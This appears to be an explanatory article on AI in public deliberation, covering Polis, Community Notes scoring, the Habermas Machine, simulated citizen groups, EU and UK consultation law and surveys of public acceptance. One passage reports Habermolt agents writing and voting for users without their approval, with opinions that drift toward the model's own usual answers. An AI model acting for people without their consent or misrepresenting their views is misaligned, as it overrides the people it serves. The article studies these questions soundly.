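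Taiwan's Uber consultation of 2015 put more pressure on officials. It used Polis, without a language model, to show where the opinion groups agreed. Officials then discussed the points of agreement with Uber and the taxi companies in a meeting that anyone could watch online. The government used several of these points in new rules for app-based taxis in 2016, but Uber and the government continued to fight over licensing. Uber suspended its service in February 2017 after heavy fines and returned two months later in partnership with licensed car-rental firms.

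### Community Notes, where a score decides

Users of X can propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate how helpful each note is. The scoring software looks for notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. In its basic form, it fits this formula to the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and iᵤ is how generous the rater is. The positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints are fᵤ and fₙ, which the software works out from the ratings alone. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness regardless of viewpoint. In the basic version, everyone on X sees the note once iₙ reaches 0.40.

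In this example, μ is 0.2, every iᵤ is zero, and nine out of ten raters are at +1 on the scale of viewpoints:

| Note | iₙ | fₙ | Rating from people at +1 | Rating from people at −1 | Average rating | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.74 | No |
| B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.69 | Yes |

Note A is more popular, but note B appears because it appeals to both sides. This method resembles Polis's score for agreement across groups, except that no official reads the result before it takes effect. Language models have been able to propose notes since 2025, but people's ratings still determine which ones appear.

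Full automation is easier to defend for notes than for decisions about a street, because mistakes are easier to reverse. A bad note can disappear once more people have rated it, but a shop that loses its deliveries for a year may not reopen. The people affected by notes also keep rating them, whereas forty residents might vote on a draft only once.

### When advice becomes decisive

An advisory text can decide the outcome in practice if nobody has the time, information or alternatives to depart from it. In a large consultation, one official reading 50,000 responses at two minutes each would need about 42 forty-hour weeks. If the minister wants an answer in six weeks, the department needs seven full-time readers or has to rely on the summary. Checking the model's labels is faster, but it can become a formality, as Consult's median review time of 19 seconds suggests.

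Officials may also accept a tool's output without enough scrutiny, partly because it seems neutral. The OECD warns of this tendency, known as "automation bias". A lack of technical skill can make it worse, since officials who don't understand the tool find it harder to spot mistakes.

The lack of an alternative draft is perhaps the hardest problem to notice. Suppose the council receives a polished plan for Saturday closures two days before its meeting. Councillors can amend it, but someone would have to write the amendment, estimate its cost and find support. Many will compare the plan only with leaving the street as it is, which gives an advisory draft much the same power as Romer and Rosenthal's take-it-or-leave-it offer.

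Some remedies are simple. The council could ask for two drafts that differ on the main point, require officers to read a random sample of letters before they open the summary, and leave two weeks between the draft and the vote. Each would use up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

### How often do officials depart from the output?

There are few counts of how often governments act on the results. Hsiao and colleagues reported in 2018 that vTaiwan, the process behind the Uber consultation, had covered 26 national issues and that about 80% had led to decisive government action. But a ministry can act on an issue without following what participants said, and one of the researchers, Audrey Tang, was also Taiwan's digital minister at the time. The figure is also little evidence about language models, because vTaiwan relied on vote clustering and meetings.

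Decision-makers may ignore the tools' output more often than they simply obey it. The OECD says the effect of citizen participation on policy is often limited or hard to assess, and blames weak political will, poor feedback to participants and one-off processes that have no fixed place in government.

Even a good count would be hard to interpret. If councils adopt 95 of 100 AI-written drafts, the drafts may be excellent or the councillors may be approving them without scrutiny. A better test would be an experiment that many councils agree to join. In each council, officers would prepare two drafts with equal support among residents, one for closing streets on Saturdays only and one for full closure, and send councillors one of them at random. If 80% of the councils that receive the Saturday draft close their streets on Saturdays only, compared with 30% of the others, the choice of draft has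 shifted the decision in half of the councils. An effect near zero would mean that councillors were deciding for themselves.

### AI agents that speak and rank for people

Everyone in the cases so far at least voted or wrote for themselves. On Habermolt, a user's AI agent can write and vote without them. It keeps notes on the user's views in a memory file. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those for which its notes seem sufficient. Low and colleagues report that by May 2026 the platform had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. No government has to act on the winning statements, but the winner on the platform can change without any user having approved anything.

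The agents' opinions are suspiciously alike. Low and colleagues compared the texts' embeddings, which represent meaning as vectors, using a measure where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Longer memory files did not make opinions more distinctive.

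The model may be filling gaps in its notes with its own usual answer. But the comparison includes 766 opinions written from memory and only 33 from interviews, and people who sit through an interview may already hold stronger or more unusual views. Interviewing the same users after their agents had written from memory would separate the two explanations.

The method for handling new statements creates another difficulty. When somebody adds one, the platform inserts it in the middle of every agent's existing ranking until the agent next updates it. Low and colleagues call this an unbiased starting position, but it can still decide the winner. Suppose three agents have ranked statements A, B and C before D arrives:

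| Agent | Old ranking | With D in second place | With D in third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, D, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 2 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A | B, C, D, A |
| 3 | C, A, B | C, D, A, B | C, A, D, B |

The middle of four places falls between second and third, so the software has to round. If it puts D second, D beats each of the others by 2 to 1 and wins under the Schulze method. If it puts D third, D loses to each of them by 2 to 1. Neither the three agents nor their users have assessed D. The agents can correct this later, but if a council acted on the result immediately, the rounding rule would have determined whether D won.

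Users can inspect and change everything their agents do, and a weekly email points them to the action most likely to misrepresent them. The low number of revisions on Habermolt suggests that few do so. Correcting the memory file affects only future opinions, so users have to find and fix old ones one by one, which takes longer the more discussions the agent has joined. For a decision like the one about the shopping street, an agent could sensibly draft an opinion and wait for its user's approval. This would give up much of the time saved, but the user's silence would no longer be treated as consent.

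### Groups with no people in them

A council could go further and simulate the residents' discussion. The OECD thinks people may one day own agents that represent them in consultations. In its chapter on risks, it says simulated citizens might help in special cases, such as representing future generations, but governments should not treat simulations as a substitute for involving citizens.

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) tested how well simulated groups reproduce real ones. The human groups had discussed a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao replayed 100 of these discussions with one AI agent per person, starting each agent with the answer its human counterpart had given before the discussion. Shao ran the agents on one DeepSeek model, in an ordinary chat mode and in a reasoning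 mode.

About a fifth of the people never posted a message, while the agents nearly always did. Counting silent people's earlier answers as their final ones would make the human groups look more divided than they were, so Shao also compared only the 45 groups in which everyone had posted. All members gave the same final answer in 51.1% of the human groups, 85.2% of the chat-mode groups and 95.6% of the reasoning-mode groups. A different way of handling silent members, based on the answers people actually submitted in 98 groups, gave nearly the same gaps between the human and agent groups.

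More agreement did not mean better answers. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with neutral words, 98.7% of the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, but 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer. Discussion explained little of the agreement in reasoning mode. On the original puzzle, the agents reached the same answer in 91% of groups even when they couldn't see one another's messages. They were all the same model, so they had little need to persuade each other. In chat mode, seeing the messages raised agreement from 31% to 87%.

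The result comes from one puzzle with a correct answer, so the figures may not apply to a dispute about values. On a subjective task, Shao found that simulated groups agreed too little. A council therefore couldn't correct the error by subtracting 40 points from the consensus a simulation produced. It would have to ask the residents to find out which way the simulation was wrong.

### What EU and UK law require

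The EU's AI Act lists influencing the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one, as a high-risk use of AI. This entry excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as software that organises a campaign's logistics. As worded, it also doesn't cover a tool that summarises letters for the council in a consultation about a shopping street, because the consultation is neither an election nor a referendum.

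The law is less clear if the council holds a local referendum and shows voters an AI-written group statement beforehand. Under the Act, the category depends on a system's intended purpose, and a developer could argue that its mediator helps people find common ground without favouring any result. Unintended steering, like the shift in the charity experiment, could then fall outside the category even though it changed votes.

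High-risk systems are subject to duties on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Developers must also design them so that their overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which can make its advice decisive. Under the Act's original text, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the Act, moves the date to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

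A separate rule requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated a text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A council that meets both conditions could therefore publish a summary without telling residents that a model wrote it.

The UK has no equivalent act, but its courts have long set standards for public consultations. The standards come from *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), and the Supreme Court endorsed them in *Moseley v Haringey* (2014). A public body must consult while its plans can still change, give people enough information to respond intelligently, allow them enough time, and conscientiously take their responses into account. These standards apply even when the body chooses to consult without being required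 to. They don't oblige it to do what most respondents want.

Ministers and councillors also don't have to read every response themselves. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal accepted that a minister can rely on a briefing from officials. But the officials must pass on everything the law requires the minister to consider, unless the minister already knows it. The judges were considering briefings by civil servants, but the same reasoning would apply to one written by a model.

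In the shopping street example, this makes the wheelchair user's letter more important than one letter in forty would usually be. The Equality Act 2010 requires British councils to have due regard to the needs of disabled people. If the one-page summary leaves out the parking near the pharmacy and nobody raises it another way, the councillors could read the whole summary, vote in good faith, and still make a decision that a court can overturn.

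## Is an AI-mediated agreement legitimate, and do people accept it?

In one common sense, a decision is legitimate if the people it binds have good reason to accept it, including those who wanted something else. A council can follow the law when it closes the shopping street and still leave residents wondering why they should accept the closure. Whether they do accept it is a separate question. Residents might welcome a slanted AI-drafted statement because they think a machine has no opinions, or reject a fair one because they dislike AI.

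### Approval without an exchange of reasons

Most of the philosophical critics start from the theory of deliberative democracy, which holds that a collective decision gets its legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning behind it, not from adding up preferences (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Under this theory, people have to exchange reasons as equals and be open to changing their minds.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that participants in the Habermas Machine only write opinions and judge drafts, and do both alone, so nobody has to defend a view to someone who disagrees. The paper also argues that looking for the text with the most support takes preferences as given, whereas deliberation should help people work out what their preferences ought to be. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks AI can help deliberation but questions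 what kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" produces.

Suppose all forty residents approve closing the street on Saturdays, but the cyclists see this as the first step to closing it all week, while the shopkeepers expect it to fail within a year and end the idea. The two sides have agreed to different things. In a discussion, somebody would probably have asked what happens after the first year.

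The critics also think the machine's developers misread Habermas as saying that ideal deliberation ends in agreement. Palomo Hernández cites a 2022 article in which Habermas calls consensus "unattainable". On this reading, Habermas asks people to be willing to be convinced when they argue, and they can do that and still disagree at the end.

Tessler and colleagues (2026) reply that the machine's statements are proposals, which people can criticise, revise and finally approve or reject. They borrow the term "common ground" from linguistics, where it means the things people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. On this view, any legitimacy comes from what people do with the statement, so it needs no authority of its own. Revel and Pénigaud similarly argue that an AI-written statement is legitimate only if people can freely judge it and claim it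 as their own. They also count thinking a question through alone, with a model supplying objections, as a kind of deliberation, though they accept that it doesn't involve people persuading one another.

This reply works if people discuss the draft afterwards. If the forty residents get the draft on Monday and argue about it on Thursday, they can discover that they interpret it differently. In the experiments, participants had no such discussion and could not reject both drafts in the final vote. A council that relies on this reply has to hold the discussion and give residents the option to reject the draft.

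Some of Palomo Hernández's other criticisms are weaker. The criticism that the machine defines fairness as the highest average satisfaction fits the 2022 system better than the Habermas Machine, which uses rankings. A language model wrote the questions for the experiments, and the developers removed those likely to provoke offensive answers, which limited what participants could debate. But as Palomo Hernández acknowledges, a town could use the same tool with its own questions.

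### What do people lose if they never meet?

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines people sitting in separate pods and making policy by talking only to the Habermas Machine. He thinks the disagreement and emotion of a real meeting are valuable because they help people understand what others care about. The 2024 experiments measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to respect or trust the other side.

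Tessler and colleagues concede that it may be hard to build trust and empathy through digital mediation, and that a policy with support in principle can fail in practice if people don't trust one another. But they see an advantage in privacy, since people may be more honest when they don't have to please a group. Revel and Pénigaud likewise warn that members of a face-to-face assembly may converge because they conform.

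The main reply appeals to Fishkin's trilemma, the tension between equal voice, mass participation and careful discussion. If 1,000 residents each spoke to all the others for three minutes, the meeting would last 50 hours. The usual solution is to invite fewer people, which protects equality and discussion among those who attend but excludes everyone else. Most people will never be invited to a citizens' assembly, and according to Revel and Pénigaud, only about 8% to 13% of those who are invited accept. Tessler and colleagues argue that a decision can affect far more people than discussed it, so the benefits of meeting in person have to be weighed against the disadvantage to those left out.

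This argument is good for a national consultation but poor for the shopping street, where the forty residents could meet in a hall. It is also untested with large groups, since those in the experiments had at most five members. And it partly assumes something the critics deny, that writing and criticising a text alone counts as discussion. Without that assumption, collecting 1,000 private opinions achieves mass participation, and perhaps equal voice, but not careful discussion. Palomo Hernández adds that scale also depends on organisations, such as a shopkeepers' association, that carry a small group's arguments to the wider public. These organisations have no role in the machine's procedure.

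Assemblies also give their members collective agency, which gathering more private opinions can't replace. Revel and Pénigaud call assemblies the "clear winner" on this measure, because members come to see themselves as a group and take responsibility for their proposals. Residents who had worked on the closure together could send three people to the council meeting to defend it and respond to amendments. If they had each approved a text at home, nobody would have the standing to say which changes the group would accept.

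A convener can also use AI while still having people talk to each other. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gelauff and colleagues, in which people held small-group video discussions with an automated moderator. They rated the discussions as highly as people with human moderators did, including on whether they had learned a lot about people very different from themselves. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the gap between the two members who disagreed most shrank by 0.56 points in groups whose members had reflected with a chatbot before talking to each other, compared with 0.37 or 0.45 in the other groups. The extra convergence is modest and doesn't measure respect, but these participants had to respond to the people they disagreed with.

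### Should everyone count equally when some have more to lose?

Spang and Coeckelbergh raise a third complaint in an e-letter to *Science* about the Habermas Machine. They object that counting every member equally ignores how much more some people have at stake. In the shopping street example, the machine would give equal weight to the rankings of a shopkeeper whom the closure might put out of business, a wheelchair user who might no longer be able to reach the pharmacy, and a neighbour who might gain only a quieter Saturday.

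No direct reply seems to have appeared. Tessler and colleagues come closest when they remark that a convener could change the voting rule to amplify minority voices. But a minority is not always the group with the most to lose, and could be ten cyclists who would enjoy a smoother ride.

If people with high stakes get extra votes, someone has to decide who qualifies and how many votes they get, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate their stake. Suppose thirty residents want to remove the parking bays near the pharmacy and ten need to keep them. If each of the ten counts as three people, the vote is tied at 30 to 30. If each counts as four, the ten win by 40 to 30. Equal votes avoid these problems, and Revel and Pénigaud point out that "one person, one vote" also makes people's equality concrete and easy to see.

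A better approach may be to account for unequal stakes in the policy instead of the vote. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States changed its system for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, the system considered time on the waiting list and the expected gain in years of life. Critics asked whether it treated older people unfairly and overlooked medical urgency. After several rounds of consultation with the public, including patients, a new system weighed ten factors. Tessler and colleagues use the example to make a different point, that the process took 20 years, which they see as its main drawback. But the example also shows that a group can agree to give more to those with greater needs without giving anyone extra votes.

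The council could do something similar by requiring every draft to keep disabled parking near the pharmacy, but only if it learns about the need before drafting starts. In private mediation, the wheelchair user has to rely on the model to pass that need on, whereas at a meeting she could explain it herself and neighbours might change their votes.

### Can an agreement hide a conflict?

Palomo Hernández's other main objection is that the machine has no way of determining that people's positions are irreconcilable. Councils often act without agreement, by voting, although the machine's developers described agreement as "a prerequisite to act collectively". Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, argue more broadly that treating technology as a fix for democracy's problems takes the politics out of them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's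 *AI and Democratic Publics* similarly criticizes mini-publics, small groups of citizens brought together to deliberate, for suggesting that "we can have democracy without politics", as if a good enough procedure could remove differences in power.

If closing the street would raise rents, for example, landlords might gain and their tenants might lose. Both could endorse a sentence about "a livelier street that works for local business". The sentence would be true, but it would leave out the higher rents that tenants would pay.

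Revel and Pénigaud trace the problem to the idea of a "collective will". They argue that a group has no single will waiting for the right tool to discover it. Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same rankings, people may vote differently in public and in secret, and philosophers don't agree on what the will of the people would be. Each method therefore constructs its own version:

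| Method | What it presents as the group's view |
|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample's immediate answers to fixed questions |
| Deliberative poll | What people would think after learning about and discussing the issue |
| Polis | Statements accepted by people who otherwise disagree |
| Generative social choice | A list with a statement for every large enough group |
| Habermas Machine | One text that does well in predicted and real rankings |

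Revel and Pénigaud call these results "reasonable representations". They change when people's opinions change, so they are not arbitrary, but they are interpretations and can be wrong. A council should use them for general direction and decide for itself how to proceed.

For the same reason, Revel and Pénigaud oppose letting such a text take effect by itself. Residents can't check how the model weighed their words, and a model can't be held accountable for its choice as a councillor can. They also worry about officials using the output to justify decisions already made. An official who presents one text as exactly what the people want can dismiss anyone who objects as an opponent of the people.

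One reply to this objection is to have the software report disagreement. Tessler and colleagues suggest statements of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which could become the agenda for the next discussion. Revel and Pénigaud propose tools called "AI Reflectors", which would prompt people to reflect and then describe their common ground and their irreconcilable differences. These tools don't yet have a detailed technical design.

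*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) offers a more detailed plan, also untested. Every draft would have to include at least one minority criticism and a line naming the remaining conflicts. Participants could challenge the wording three times per round, with up to two extra challenges for members of small opinion groups, and people would have a final veto. A checklist with a similar aim in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) asks conveners whether they have planned for disagreement as well as agreement, and whether participants recognise the result as legitimate.

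These proposals address the criticism that an AI mediator must always produce agreement. But telling the model that it can mention conflicts may not be enough. The Habermas Machine ranks its drafts, so a draft that said "the tenants would pay for this" would have to rank above a more pleasant one that both sides liked. Zaghouani's rule avoids this by requiring the line in every draft. The council would then learn that landlords and tenants disagree, but councillors, whom residents can vote out for a bad decision, would still have to decide who should give way.

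### Who would stay away?

These arguments are about whether people should accept the result, but some people may not want to take part in a process that AI runs. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, tested this with 1,850 adults in Germany, matched to the population by age, gender, region and education.

Each participant read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, drawn at random from twelve that included summarising contributions, mapping arguments and checking facts. Three descriptions said that "AI tools" would do the task, and three said that people would. After each description, participants rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the deliberation to be.

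| | People do the task | AI does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in taking part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expect good quality | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this difference the "AI penalty". On a seven-point scale, average interest was 0.30 points lower with AI (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.34), and expected quality was 0.29 points lower. The effect is fairly small, since 0.30 points is about 15% of the standard deviation of people's answers.

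People were especially doubtful about using AI to summarise contributions, structure arguments and combine opinions, the tasks many experts think suit it best. They rated AI and humans about equally for fact-checking.

The AI version was most off-putting to people who see AI as a danger to society. Other things equal, each extra point on the scale of perceived AI risk lowered interest in the AI version by a further 0.13. The drop in interest would be about 0.56 for someone two points above the average and close to zero for someone two points below it. The drop was smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI, those who used it more often, and those who thought it could have a personality, consciousness or morals. General attitudes to technology made no difference.

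Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new "deliberative divide" that cuts across the familiar ones of education and social background. Such a divide is hard to correct because a convener who selects residents by age, gender and education could match the town on all three and still recruit too few people who distrust AI. The distortion would probably be worst in a consultation about AI itself, like the one in California.

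The researchers asked the 761 people who had shown little or no interest in at least one AI version to explain why in their own words. About 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with people. Explaining how the software works might reassure some of the first group but would do little for the second.

The survey measured what people say they would do, and nearly half expressed interest in the human-run version, several times the share who accept a real invitation to a citizens' assembly. The descriptions also presented AI as a replacement for human moderators, but a town could use both. The data come from one country in February 2025, and opinions may have changed since then as more people have used AI.

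### Why are users more positive?

People who have used these tools are generally more positive. In surveys after the Habermas Machine sessions, participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome. They often said they had learned about the issue and other people's views, and that they liked the process. People in the charity experiment preferred having an AI facilitator. There are exceptions, such as the junior members who felt ignored when an AI passed on their objections.

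The two sets of findings are compatible, partly because they come from different people. Most of the Habermas Machine's participants came through an online research platform, so they had already agreed to take part. Suppose a town invites 100 residents and the German figures hold exactly. Forty would join the AI-run process and 47 the human-run one. If 36 of the 40 are satisfied, a survey of users will show 90% satisfaction but leave out the seven people who stayed away because of the AI.

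Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge that trying a tool may also change people's minds about it. Someone who expects a machine to garble their opinion may be pleasantly surprised by a clear statement that includes it. Respondents to the German survey were also judging AI as a moderator in general, while the Habermas Machine's users judged a particular text about a discussion they had just taken part in. Some of these users' satisfaction may be misplaced if, as Sætra worries, people who see AI as neutral read its text less critically.

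Surveying the same people before and after they use a tool can show whether using it changes their opinion of it. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes a study that surveys participants before and after each process. In one process, an AI agent interviews each participant and then represents them in a discussion with other agents. In another, a single "policy writer" agent works from the interviews alone. However, the study includes only people who agreed to try the tools.

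To measure how many people stay away, a convener would have to send real invitations, which Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also recommend. A national government could run two versions of a consultation, one with human moderators and one with AI, and invite each person to one of them at random. If 10% accept the human version, the government would need to send about 3,200 invitations for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 8% for the AI version. It should also send a short questionnaire on the policy itself to people who decline. If their opinions match those of the people who took part, the AI penalty has made the group smaller without changing its views. If they don't, the group's agreement may not represent the public, even if its members are satisfied with it.
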